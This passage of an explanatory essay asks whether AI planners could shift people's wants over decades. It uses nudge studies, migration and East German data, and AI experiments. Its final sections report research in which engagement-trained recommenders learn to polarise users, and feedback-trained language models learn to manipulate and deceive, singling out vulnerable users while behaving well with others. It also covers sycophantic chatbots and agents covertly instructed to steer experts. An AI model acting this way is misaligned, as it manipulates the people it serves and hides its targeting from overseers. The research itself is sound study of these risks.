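| Northwest | 0.64 | 0.58 | 92% | 0.29 |
| Southwest | 0.84 | 0.63 | 75% | 0.38 |

*Kilowatt-hours a day, compared with households that never got letters. The average household used about 30. The period after the letters stopped lasted 27 to 33 months. The shares are calculated from the other columns.*

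The saving shrank by 10% to 20% a year after the letters stopped, four to eight times more slowly than it had between the first letters. If it kept shrinking at that pace, it would disappear in five to ten years. Households that kept getting letters saved 50% to 60% more than those whose letters had stopped, so they were still responding to the letters in the third to fifth years.

Repetition therefore seems to have built up something that lasted. Allcott and Rogers call it a "capital stock", which could be habits, such as turning off lights, or equipment, such as efficient bulbs. They found that few of the savings came from utilities' upgrade programmes, but they couldn't separate the effect of habits from that of smaller purchases.

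Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues (2026), in *Do The Effects of Nudges Persist?*, separated changes in behaviour from changes in equipment by looking at what happened when people moved house. The letters about saving electricity stopped when the resident left, but the meter still recorded the home's use. If the next resident also used less than residents of comparable homes, the saving must have come from the building. Using data on nearly 140,000 movers in 38 experiments, they estimated a long-term saving of 2.1% before the move, 52% of which remained in the home afterwards. On this estimate, equipment accounts for about half of what looked like a lasting change in behaviour.

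The method works only if the letters didn't affect who moved in or out and the equipment stayed in the home. If people took their efficient bulbs with them, the method would wrongly attribute some of the equipment's savings to habit. Habits accounted for most of the effect in rented homes and in homes that had used more energy than their neighbours, while equipment accounted for most of it in homes with electric heating.

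The split suggests that the saving from habits fades faster than the total saving. If the saving from equipment doesn't fade at all, the whole yearly loss of 10% to 20% falls on the 48% that comes from habits, which would shrink by about 21% to 42% in the first year. This calculation is rough because it combines estimates from different samples and because equipment also wears out.

Letters and messages that compare people with others have also raised charitable giving, saving, tax compliance and voter turnout in the short term, but Brandon and colleagues report that only the effects on energy and water use persisted once the messages stopped. They think this is because people can buy equipment that goes on saving water or energy, whereas few such devices exist for voting or giving. They suggest pairing nudges with defaults, such as a standing donation, to make the effects last.

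A default in Ruth's planner could work the same way. If it renewed her concert subscription every year, she would keep going even if her taste hadn't changed. Changed circumstances could also look like a changed taste in the carry-over test, because Ruth would still have her season ticket and the friends she made at concerts when she chose from a neutral list. As with the electricity meters, a move to another city would help separate the effects of taste and circumstances.

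### Brands and food

People also keep their tastes when they move. Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2012), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, combined records of what American households bought with information about where they had lived. Two shoppers in the same town see the same shelves, prices and advertisements. If one of them used to live where a different coffee brand led the market, and she still buys more of that brand than her neighbour does, where she used to live probably explains the difference.

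Bronnenberg and colleagues found that brand preferences depended on past experience and were highly persistent. They estimated that these preferences explain 40% of the differences in brands' market shares between places, and their simulations suggest that they create large barriers for new brands. If Ruth's planner introduced her to one chain of concert halls, the chain could therefore keep its advantage for years after she switched to a planner that didn't favor any chain.

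This is better evidence of changed tastes than the energy results, because newcomers and locals share the same surroundings. But it concerns only the choice between brands of an everyday product, and someone could switch coffee brands, or stay with one for life, without any change in what she wants from her mornings.

Food tastes can persist across generations. Keralans ate thirteen times as much rice as wheat, and Punjabis ate ten times as much wheat as rice, although the relative price of the two grains was similar in both states. Atkin's *Trade, Tastes, and Nutrition in India* (2013) attributes such differences to habits formed in childhood. Families fed their children whatever grew well locally and was therefore cheap, and the children still preferred it as adults. Atkin measures taste as the part of a household's food budget that prices and total spending on food don't explain.

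In an earlier version, Atkin found that people who had moved between states got fewer calories for the same spending on food than otherwise similar people, and that the difference disappeared only two generations after the move. The data come from the 1980s, as MIT News notes, but Atkin gives reasons to think the findings still apply. One is that an official inquiry into the Bengal famine of 1943 found that people used to rice were reluctant to eat wheat even when food was desperately short.

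A change of taste seems a more natural explanation for this than cooking skills, because migrants had years to learn new dishes and were giving up calories, even though some of their households probably had few to spare. Skills may still account for some of it, since a woman who learnt to cook rice from her mother may never have learnt to make good flatbread.

Childhood plays a large part in Atkin's explanation, and Ruth was thirty-five when she got her planner. His result may apply more to her nieces, if they grow up eating meals that planners choose for the family.

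### East Germans after reunification

These studies concern particular goods. For 45 years after the Second World War, East Germans lived under a state that shaped much more of life, including work, schooling, the press and television. In *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) used the division of Germany to test whether a political system changes what people want from the state. The Allies set the border through bargaining and according to where their armies stood, not according to Germans' views, and average incomes on the two sides had been almost the same before the war.

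In 1997 and 2002, a large German household survey asked people who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, the elderly, families, and people who need care. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln counted the answers "only the state" and "mostly the state" as support for state provision. People who had lived in East Germany before reunification gave these answers more often, even after adjustment for income, education, occupation and other differences. The gap was larger among older people, who had lived under communism for longer.

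About three million people left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. If those who disliked a strong state were more likely to leave, the East would have become more favourable to it without anyone changing their mind. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln argue that if migration alone explained the gap between East and West, the gap should have stayed constant for each individual after reunification, and it didn't. Migration therefore can't be the only cause, though it may have contributed.

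East Germans were also much more likely than West Germans to think that social conditions determine how well people do in life. Someone who believes this has a reason to favour state help, even if she cares about the poor no more than anyone else does. Part of the gap in support for state help could therefore reflect a derived preference, which would change with the belief.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that the gap between East and West Germans' views on the role of the state would almost disappear in about 20 to 40 years if it closed at a steady pace. About a third of the closing came from older people dying and younger ones growing up, and the rest from individuals changing their views. Individual change therefore closed only about 1.7% to 3.3% of the original gap a year.

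Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln (2023), in *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, found that the gap remained 27 years after reunification and was closing more slowly than before. The push-and-decay rule predicts such a slowdown, since a fixed share of a shrinking gap is a smaller amount each year. But the slowdown could also mean that some of the gap won't fade. The study also found stronger support for the state among young East Germans, which the researchers attributed to parents passing on their views. For example, people born in the 1990s with at least one East German parent were more likely to think that the state should provide financial security for families and the elderly.

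After reunification, both groups lived under the same system. Under the push-and-decay rule, that system pushes both groups equally, so the gap between them closes at the rate of decay. Under Curmei and colleagues' rule, nothing fades on its own, and the gap closes only because new experiences pull both groups towards the same place. The German data fit either explanation. The energy study suggests that some fading happens without a new push, because households' energy savings shrank after the letters stopped, even though nobody had started urging them to use more.

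### Thirty years at each rate

To compare the rates, a yearly rate has to become a monthly one:

monthly decay = 1 − (1 − yearly decay)^(1/12)

A loss of 10% a year is about 0.87% a month. The table applies the same invented push of 0.01 points a month to Ruth's liking for concerts.

| Evidence | Decay per month | Time for half to fade | Ruth's shift after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate saving after an early energy letter | 30% | 2 months | 0.03 |
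| Nudges in general | 19% | 3 months | 0.05 |
| Habit part of the energy saving, after two years of letters | 1.9–4.4% | 1–3 years | 0.2–0.5 |
| Whole energy saving, after two years of letters | 0.9–1.8% | 3–7 years | 0.5–1.1 |
| East Germans' views of the state, individual change only | 0.14–0.28% | 20–41 years | 2.3–2.8 |

*Calculated from the published estimates, treating each as a constant share lost per month.*

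For nudges in general, a meta-analysis by DellaVigna and Linos, which Brandon and colleagues cite, found that the average effect was 0.7% smaller for each extra day over which researchers evaluated a nudge. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.4, and it comes from comparing different studies instead of following the same people.

For Ruth's shift to exceed one point, less than about 11% of it can fade each year, so half of any change must survive for about six years. The German rate is easily slow enough. The rate for the whole energy saving is slow enough only at the slow end of its range, and half of that saving probably came from equipment. The habit part fades much too fast. Brand and food tastes seem likely to last long enough, though the persistence Atkin found includes parents passing their tastes on to their children.

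A single decay rate may not fit both short and long exposure. In the energy study, savings faded much more slowly after two years of letters than after the first few letters. If the same were true of an AI planner, researchers who measured fading after a month of use would underestimate how long the effects of several years of use would last.

Habituation would make the shift smaller. Suppose that Ruth's monthly push fell to a fifth of its original size after four months, roughly as the immediate response to the letters did. Her shift after thirty years would then be about 0.1 to 0.2 points at the decay rates for the whole energy saving, and 0.5 to 0.6 at the German rates. The larger shift would still be noticeable on a ten-point scale.

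### How far a planner resembles a move or a regime

Studies of people who move to another state measure how fast a taste fades after the influence that shaped it ends. Movers leave their old shops behind, and many suppliers then compete for their business. Ruth's planner, however, keeps influencing her for as long as she uses it.

A planner may also influence many parts of life at once. If it plans Ruth's meals and spending as well as her evenings, concerts could lead to dinners near the concert hall, friends who join her for both, and a budget that covers them. These changes would then help her taste for concerts last, much as efficient bulbs made the electricity savings last. A taste for a coffee brand seldom has this kind of support, so the brand results could underestimate how long such a change would last.

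East Germany is the closest comparison for breadth, but it probably overstates what a planner could do. Its citizens couldn't choose another supplier, and many had grown up under the system and been taught its doctrines at school. Ruth uses her planner by choice and can ask Anna what she did at the weekend.

Unlike a landscape or a border, a planner can change what it offers. When Ruth tires of string quartets, it can suggest jazz and then opera, and this variety might influence her for longer than repeating one suggestion would. Opower varied the tips from one letter to the next, and households still responded after years, although nobody tested whether the variety was the reason.

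Changes to the planner can also weaken its long-run influence. East Germany kept the same system for 45 years, but AI companies often replace their models, and a new model may have a different lean. Suppose that every two years a new version, at random, pushes Ruth either towards or away from concerts by 0.01 points a month. At the German decay rates, the typical shift after thirty years would be about 0.6 to 0.7 points, compared with 2.3 to 2.8 if the lean never changed.

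## What experiments with AI systems have found over hours, weeks and months

Experiments with AI systems have lasted from a few minutes to about a month, but researchers have rarely gone back to the same people after they stopped using the AI. Most of the results are therefore about the AI's initial influence, not how that influence fades. It also matters whether an experiment recorded a choice people made while using the AI, an opinion they gave soon afterwards, or a want that lasted after they stopped using it.

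### A few minutes

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues. Some used an AI assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side, and their own attitudes moved towards that side. Most didn't notice the bias, and warning them about it didn't remove the effect. The suggestions also moved people further than reading similar arguments did. Similarly, in survey experiments by Strandberg and colleagues, people who argued for a false answer shifted further than people who merely confirmed it. But people gave these opinions soon after writing, so the results don't show how long the change lasts.

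Two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* come closer to measuring what people want. People recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI system or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a partner, and the two exchanged text messages for five minutes. Of those who talked to the AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a human. The difference appeared whether people had first wanted a human or an AI.

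People who had asked for an AI and got a stranger also became more likely to choose a stranger next time, so part of the effect seems to be people coming to prefer whatever they have just tried. In everyday life this would favour the AI, because it is available at any hour.

People may also have corrected a belief. Before the conversation, those who wanted a human expected much less emotional support from an AI. After talking to one for five minutes, they rated its support as highly as the people who had chosen an AI from the start had expected to. Someone who wants to feel understood can switch to a chatbot because she learns it is better at this than she thought, without any change in what she wants.

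### An hour with an agent that leans

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin randomly assigned which way an AI agent leaned and observed what professionals did. The 50 participants were experienced in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with the effects of actions. Each used Claude Code to analyse data for a fictional farming cooperative that had run an advice programme for its members, then recommended whether to roll the programme out or discontinue it.

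*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the four decisions in the analysis, each of which had two defensible options. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision, and hidden instructions told the agent which one it was. The agent had to make an honest case, leave the data alone, and give way if the data clearly went against it. The analysts didn't know that the agent had been told to favour an option. The last column of the table comes from a Ukrainian news report, OBOZ.UA's *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями*.

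| Decision | One option | The other option | Analysts who went with the agent's lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight farms | By how much they produce | Every farm equally | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Compare levels of output, with adjustments | Compare changes over time | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | All members | Only those enrolled in the programme | 81% |

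On average, 86% of choices matched the coin; about half would have done so if the agent had had no influence. An analyst whose agent leaned towards an option was 72 percentage points more likely to choose it than one whose agent leaned the other way (86% against 14%).

When analysts had taken a side before the agent gave its view, they switched in 60% of cases where it disagreed with them, compared with 6% where it agreed. So the agent also influenced people who already had an opinion.

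When the analysts later explained their decisions, most remembered them accurately. In at least one answer, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and OBOZ.UA reports that the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced those who gave it more credit. So if Ruth believed that she had chosen her plans for her own reasons, her belief would be weak evidence that the planner hadn't supplied them.

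AI suggestions can also lead people to answer questions they would otherwise have left open. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian news report, describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and could always say that they didn't know. The AI suggestions were deliberately wrong. People who saw them said "I don't know" much less often, their accuracy fell to about a third of the level without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and charging for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. These were questions of fact, but if Ruth is unsure how she wants to spend a free month, a planner's three suggestions could also end her uncertainty before she has thought about it.

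### The goal stayed fixed and the recommendation moved

A coin flip also decided whether the agent leaned towards rolling the programme out or discontinuing it. This had a smaller effect. When the agent favoured a rollout, 54% of analysts recommended one, compared with 36% when it didn't. In the main analysis, which adjusts for some characteristics of the analysts, the effect is 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069. TecnoAndroid points out that the test was one-tailed, meaning it covered only an effect in the predicted direction. Testing for an effect in either direction would give a p-value of about 0.14, which is weak evidence.

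Yet the four earlier leans alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Herdagdelen and colleagues didn't plan this comparison in advance, and with 50 people it is imprecise. A plausible reason for the result is that every analyst worked to the threshold for success set in the task, a 3% to 4% improvement in productivity, and whether the programme met it depended on how the analyst measured productivity.

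Suppose, with invented numbers, that the programme raises yield per hectare by 5% but makes farming more expensive, so that yield relative to cost rises by only 1%. An analyst whose agent favours yield per hectare will find that the programme passes, and one whose agent favours yield relative to cost will find that it fails. Both analysts have served the client's goal as they understood it, but the result the client hears depends on the coin toss.

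The same could happen to Ruth. She wants to save money, and her planner suggests a concert subscription for £40 a month. The subscription saves her £60 compared with buying the same tickets singly for £100, but costs her £30 more than suppers at home for £10. If the planner always makes the first comparison, she could go on wanting to save money for thirty years while spending more than she would have on her own. The analysts' trial is consistent with the view that people's ends are fixed, since nobody's goal had to change. But it also suggests that a fixed goal gives little protection to someone who lets the planner decide how to measure progress towards it.

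Some of these decisions about means are partly decisions about ends. Counting every farm equally gives a smallholder as much weight as a large estate, while weighting by production favours the estate. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* describes such questions as coming down to "the experience and values of whoever makes the call". An analyst who took the agent's advice on weighting also accepted a view of whom the programme was for, perhaps without seeing it that way.

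The trial has several limits. Anthropic deliberately strengthened the leans, so an ordinary agent would probably have less influence. The analysts did one task for an imaginary client, and the result didn't affect them. They also had little reason to resist, because both options were defensible. TecnoAndroid's report makes the fair point that accepting a sound argument isn't the same as giving up one's independence. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news article.

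The trial's main limitation is that it recorded choices only while the agent was present. An analyst who chose yield per hectare one day because of a coin flip may have gone back to her usual measure the next. Testing whether she had come to prefer the new measure would have required giving her another dataset without the agent, which the trial did not do.

She would probably have used an agent again, though. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian report, eleven other analysts worked without AI and took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those with an agent. Six of the eleven made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50 with an agent. The eleven were less experienced on average and had chosen to work without AI, so the comparison can't show that the agent caused the difference. But if people find that an agent saves time,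 they will keep using it and be exposed to its leanings repeatedly.

### Three weeks of being agreed with

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans. Some had no AI, while the others talked every other day to one of three chatbots about matters such as relationships, careers and habits. One chatbot was sycophantic, meaning it tended to affirm what users thought, another stayed neutral, and the third challenged them.

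The researchers asked people how inclined they were to take personal problems to the chatbot and to close friends and family. People normally favoured friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. People who used the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of seven). They spent as much time with other people as before.

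The lower satisfaction seems to have come from comparing the people in their lives with the AI. With the neutral chatbot, people felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI. With the sycophantic one, the difference was 0.13. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot led people to expect that it would take more effort to get a friend, partner or relative to understand the same problem. They also felt less need to keep talking about it. If Ruth's planner always responds as if it understands her at once, Anna may begin to seem slow to her, even though Anna hasn't changed.

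The smaller gap between AI and friends appeared early in the three weeks and then persisted. This looks more like a quick adjustment that soon levelled off than the gradual build-up that a small monthly push would produce under the push-and-decay rule. Feeling understood by the AI did grow over the three weeks, and it grew faster with the sycophantic chatbot, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. The results therefore don't settle whether the effect would have grown over a year.

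The researchers asked these questions during the three weeks and at the end of them, so the answers describe an inclination while the AI was still part of people's routine. Sycophancy didn't make people withdraw from others. In another experiment with 1,099 people, the researchers tested one obvious explanation for the fall in satisfaction, that the chatbot had encouraged people to blame others in their conflicts. They found no sign of this after a single conversation.

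When 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who can choose their AI may therefore choose one that agrees with them, which could help keep its influence on them constant.

### Four weeks of liking less and wanting more

A system can also seem to want a relationship with its user. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied this quality in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They found a pattern in the internal activity of a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, that corresponds to friendly, self-disclosing, relationship-seeking replies. By adding or subtracting different amounts of this pattern, they made five versions of the model, from warm to cold. This controls the behaviour more reliably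 than an instruction, which a user might persuade the model to ignore.

In their main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, because the warm versions had become a little less engaging with each session and the cold ones a little more. If both trends had continued at the same rate, the difference would have disappeared after about twelve more sessions. This is the habituation that psychologists found when they repeated pictures and words.

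However, attachment grew. Every week the researchers asked people how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Sadness was higher on average with the warm versions, and it rose faster than with the cold ones. People who had used the warm versions also expressed a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future. But people's sense that the AI understood them fell over the month, and it fell faster with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues interpret these results by distinguishing liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, which is the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something without liking it.

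Most of the evidence on choice-induced preference change comes from ratings of how much people like things. If Ruth's ratings of concerts fell slightly every year, a test based only on liking would suggest that the planner's influence was fading, even though she might feel uneasy in a month without a concert. A carry-over test of a planner's effect on people's wants would have to record what they seek out as well as how much they enjoy it.

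Some of the growth in sadness came in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose daily access to the model. That may be a real attachment that only showed then, or a passing reaction to the end of a routine. Moderately warm versions scored highest for both appeal and attachment, so a company that made its system friendlier each year would eventually make it less appealing.

Kirk and colleagues also ran a second trial, in which 1,506 people talked to an AI once and answered questions again a month later, with no conversations in between. This comes closer to the carry-over test than anything in the main trial, because the follow-up came long after people had stopped using the AI. But one conversation is very little exposure, and wants were more likely to change in the people who had about twenty.

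### Coming to prefer the AI

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* also reports a four-week trial, run with OpenAI's help. Participants were asked to use ChatGPT, then running the GPT-4o model, for at least five minutes a day. They were randomly assigned to discuss personal topics they were given each day, non-personal topics they were given, or whatever they liked. On the first day and after 28 days, they said whether they would choose a chatbot, a person or both for talking about personal issues.

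| Daily conversations | Would choose an AI: first day | After 28 days | Would choose a person: first day | After 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal topics | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Any topic | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal topics | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

*Preferred partner for discussing personal issues, among 981 people.*

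People who talked about non-personal topics used the chatbot daily for the same four weeks, and their preference hardly moved. The mere-exposure effect predicts that everyone who used the chatbot daily would warm to it, so exposure alone doesn't explain the shift. The topic seems to matter. People who could choose any topic shifted almost as much as those in the personal group, though an AI classifier counted fewer than 10% of their conversations as emotional support, compared with 43% in the personal group. A little personal talk may be enough to cause the shift, or open conversation may have changed people's view of the chatbot in some other way.

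The analysis includes only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, largely because others missed daily tasks or surveys. People who disliked talking to a chatbot every day were probably more likely to drop out, so the shift among everyone who enrolled may have been smaller. Nobody checked whether people took their problems to a chatbot more often afterwards, and the last reported survey came at the end of the month.

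### How much this says about ends

The four-week trial measured people's taste for the chatbot itself, and its results can be read in two ways. Stigler and Becker would say that the trial did not change what people ultimately want. On their reading, people have always wanted someone to listen to them, and a month of personal conversations taught them how easily a chatbot could do that. This fits the results for non-personal topics. Someone who spent a month discussing history learnt nothing about how the chatbot would respond to her troubles, so she had no reason to change her mind about whom to tell.

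The other reading depends on what a person wants from her friends. One of Ruth's three goals is to see hers. If she values confiding in Anna, and not just being heard, then the planner can't take over that role without taking away some of the friendship. Suppose Ruth tells her planner about her work worries for ten years. She still has supper with Anna, but they have less to talk about, and by sixty-five she may have come to think of friends as pleasant company and of the planner as the one who knows her. She might still write "see my friends" on her blank page, but mean less by it.

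No experiment has followed anyone that far. The three-week study is consistent with the first step, since people were less satisfied with their social lives but spent just as much time on them. But its effects were small, and a small drop in satisfaction could also lead someone to look for better friends.

A preference for the supplier itself could matter more through its effect on what people are exposed to later. Hayek thought that rival producers and the example of other people would keep any one supplier from determining what someone wants. If Ruth takes more of her questions to the planner and fewer to Anna, she loses an influence that might have pulled her in another direction. The planner's suggestions would then have more effect on what she wants, even though they were no more persuasive than before.

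Conversations outside experiments give a rough idea of how often AI systems might influence more than people's tastes. Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might have shaped someone's beliefs, values or actions so extensively that it compromised their own judgment. It found the potential for a severe form of this in roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 conversations. At those rates, if Ruth had 360 conversations, the chance that at least one would be of this kind is between about 4% and 30%. This calculation assumes that all conversations carry the same risk, but someone who discusses her marriage with a chatbot every night runs a higher risk than someone who asks it for recipes. Anthropic also counted conversations that might have this effect, which doesn't show that anyone's values changed.

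### Feeds that changed while opinions stayed put

The largest experiments changed people's social media feeds and mostly found no detectable change in their opinions. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) studied more than 20,000 consenting users on each of Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. For three months, some users saw posts in chronological order instead of the order the platform's algorithm chose. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts, but their political attitudes, including polarisation, did not change detectably. In a related experiment, removing reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds reduced how much political news they saw and how much they knew about the news, but did not detectably change their opinions.

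In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a video site resembling YouTube that gave some people balanced recommendations and others politically slanted ones. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, the slanted recommendations had limited effects on opinions about policy.

These results count against the idea that anyone who controls what people see can quickly change what they think. They also fit the evidence that strong opinions are harder to change than vague ones, because many Americans had settled views about politics in 2020. Ruth is probably less sure how to spend a free Saturday. Unlike the agent in the analysts' trial, a feed also doesn't ask people for a goal, compare options and argue for one.

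The chatbot trials also found stability. A month of non-personal conversation did not change whom people chose to confide in. Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot had no detectable effect on people's intellectual humility (their readiness to accept that they might be wrong). In the trial with warm and cold models, people's ratings of the AI's helpfulness stayed steady while its appeal faded. People seem able to keep some judgments separate from an attachment, at least for a month.

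### What a short experiment can detect

In the earlier invented example with 1% monthly decay, Ruth's shift is only 0.03 points after three months, though it reaches 0.97 after thirty years. How many people would it take to detect 0.03 points? If ratings vary between people with a standard deviation of 2 points, an experiment that has an 80% chance of finding a difference of a given size needs about this many people in each of its two groups:

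2 × (2.8 × 2 ÷ difference)²

Detecting a difference of 0.03 would take about 70,000 people in each group. Rating everyone before the experiment as well as after it would reduce that to about 25,000, if people's two ratings correlate at 0.8. An experiment with a few hundred people per group would almost always find no effect. That finding would be accurate for three months but badly misleading about thirty years.

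Another problem with the experiments that changed people's feeds is that most users had probably been looking at algorithmic feeds for years before the researchers switched the algorithm off. If those years had changed their opinions, the experiment could only detect whether the change wore off within three months. At a decay of 1% a month, about 3% of it would have disappeared by then, and at the slower rates for East Germans' views of the state, less than 1%. We would therefore expect opinions to stay the same both if the algorithm had never mattered and if its effects lasted for decades. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by adding slanted recommendations instead of removing an existing influence, but people saw those recommendations only briefly.

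Short experiments that do find an effect are just as hard to project forward. In the trial with OpenAI, the share of people who would choose an AI for personal issues rose by 6.5 points in 28 days. At that pace everyone would choose an AI within a year, which is implausible. If the shift partly fades, the projection depends on how fast, which the trial didn't measure. If 30% of the accumulated shift faded each month, as with the first savings from an early energy letter, the share would level off at about 47%. If 19% faded, as with nudges in general, it would level off at about 60%. If only 1% faded, the projected share would pass 100% in about a year, so the monthly gain would have to shrink at some point.

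Habituation could shrink the effect, as it reduced the appeal of the warm models. But participants' attachment to those models was still growing when the trial ended, so people may find an AI less appealing without wanting it less.

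## Does an AI planner push wants in one direction?

A planner's small pushes add up over thirty years if they go the same way, but mostly cancel out if their direction is random. Each new version of a planner may push differently, but the direction could still persist if companies' training methods favour some tastes over others, if a planner learns from choices it has influenced, or if someone pays for pushes in that direction.

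### Whose taste does the scoring?

Companies train AI systems partly by scoring what they do and adjusting them to score higher. If the scores come from users, a system can raise them by giving people what they like or by changing what they like. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a system that can do both. In the standard model, called a Markov decision process, the system acts, the state of the world changes, and a fixed rule scores the result. Their version adds the user's state of mind, which each action can also change, and gives each state of mind its own scoring rule. The same action can then score badly by the user's current rule but well by the rule she would have later.

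Suppose Ruth lets her planner arrange one dinner a week for ten weeks. At first she rates home cooking 6 out of 10 and takeaway 2, but after one week of takeaway she would rate takeaway 9 and home cooking still 6. If the planner leaves her alone, she cooks every week and her ratings total 60. If it switches her to takeaway, she rates the first week 2 and the other nine weeks 9 each, for a total of 83. A planner that maximizes the total of the ratings she gives each week would switch her, but one that used her original ratings would leave her alone, because ten takeaways would then total only 20.

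Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which tastes should count, and they find a weakness in each.

| Scoring rule | What it counts | Ruth's ten weeks | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Her taste in each week | Switch her (83 against 60) | Favours making her easier to please |
| Final | Her taste at the end | Switch her (90 against 60) | Ignores everything she wanted before |
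| Initial | Her taste at the start | Leave her alone (60 against 20) | Holds her to old tastes |
| Natural shifts | The tastes she would have had without the planner | Leave her alone (60 against 20) | Can't help her improve on those tastes |
| Constrained real-time | Her taste in each week, but only for plans that don't alter how her tastes develop | Leave her alone (the only plan allowed) | May forbid nearly everything |
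| Myopic | This week's rating, ignoring later weeks | Leave her alone (6 against 2) | Misses later costs |
| Privileged | One taste that someone has picked as correct | Depends on the pick | Someone has to pick |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every taste she could come to have, none of which may be worse off than without the planner | Leave her alone (her first taste objects) | Often allows nothing |

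*Invented numbers. The planner's influence is the only thing that changes Ruth's taste in this example.*

Recommender systems that maximise clicks over a long period come closest to the real-time rule. The usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers and pick the better one, is closer to the final rule. Anything that wins the rater over, including flattery, counts in an answer's favour. Both comparisons simplify how companies train these systems.

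The initial rule would have kept Ruth on takeaway if she had already come to like it when the planner learnt her preferences, so it is less safe than it looks. It can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate being one. A system that served his initial wish would make him a poet and keep him one despite his misery.

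You also can't tell from the numbers whether a change of taste is welcome. If the example were a choir instead of takeaway, and Ruth rated her first rehearsal 2 and later ones 9, the totals would be the same, yet many people would be glad that the planner had persuaded her to go. The rule that protects every possible taste would forbid the choir as well as the takeaway.

In this model, a state of mind includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences. A planner could raise Ruth's ratings by calming her worries about salt, for example, without changing what she wants.

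### Simulated users

Training might not produce such behaviour in practice, and most of the evidence that it does comes from simulated people. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues ran the same simulated users through different recommender systems. One that planned far ahead to maximise engagement drove the users' preferences to a single spot. A short-sighted one did the same to a lesser degree. When items came at random, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted the opposite way.

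This pattern would matter most for Ruth, since people who started with different tastes all moved in one direction. The explanation is that some tastes are easier to satisfy, perhaps because more content exists for them, or because people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones. Something similar could happen with plans, since ticketed events are easier to arrange than evenings with friends. If companies trained planners on how satisfied people were with their plans, a planner that led people to want events would score better than one that led them to want company. That would affect one of Ruth's ends as well as her tastes, although nobody has tested whether this happens.

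Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call it "user tampering" when a system manipulates people's opinions through its suggestions to keep them engaged. They simulated a recommender of political content that learnt by trial and error which choices produced the most engagement over time. It consistently learnt to polarise users with its early recommendations, so that later ones matching their new views would engage them more reliably.

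The researchers designed the simulated users so that they could be polarised, following a known cause of opinion shifts on social media. The result shows that this kind of training will find a way to polarise users if one exists. The Facebook and Instagram experiments suggest that real people's opinions may be harder to shift.

Similar behaviour appears in language models. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated user feedback, such as a thumbs up. The models reliably learnt to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, the models learnt to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A planner might therefore push different users in different directions. If Ruth were lonely, her planner might encourage her to rely on it, while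 Anna's, built on the same model, would not.

User ratings give some reason to take this seriously. In Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, people gave higher ratings to conversations with greater potential to compromise the user's own judgment. They might have had other reasons for those ratings, such as the subject of the conversation. But a company that trained on the ratings without correcting for this pattern would still favour conversations that put users' judgment at greater risk.

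### Planning less far ahead

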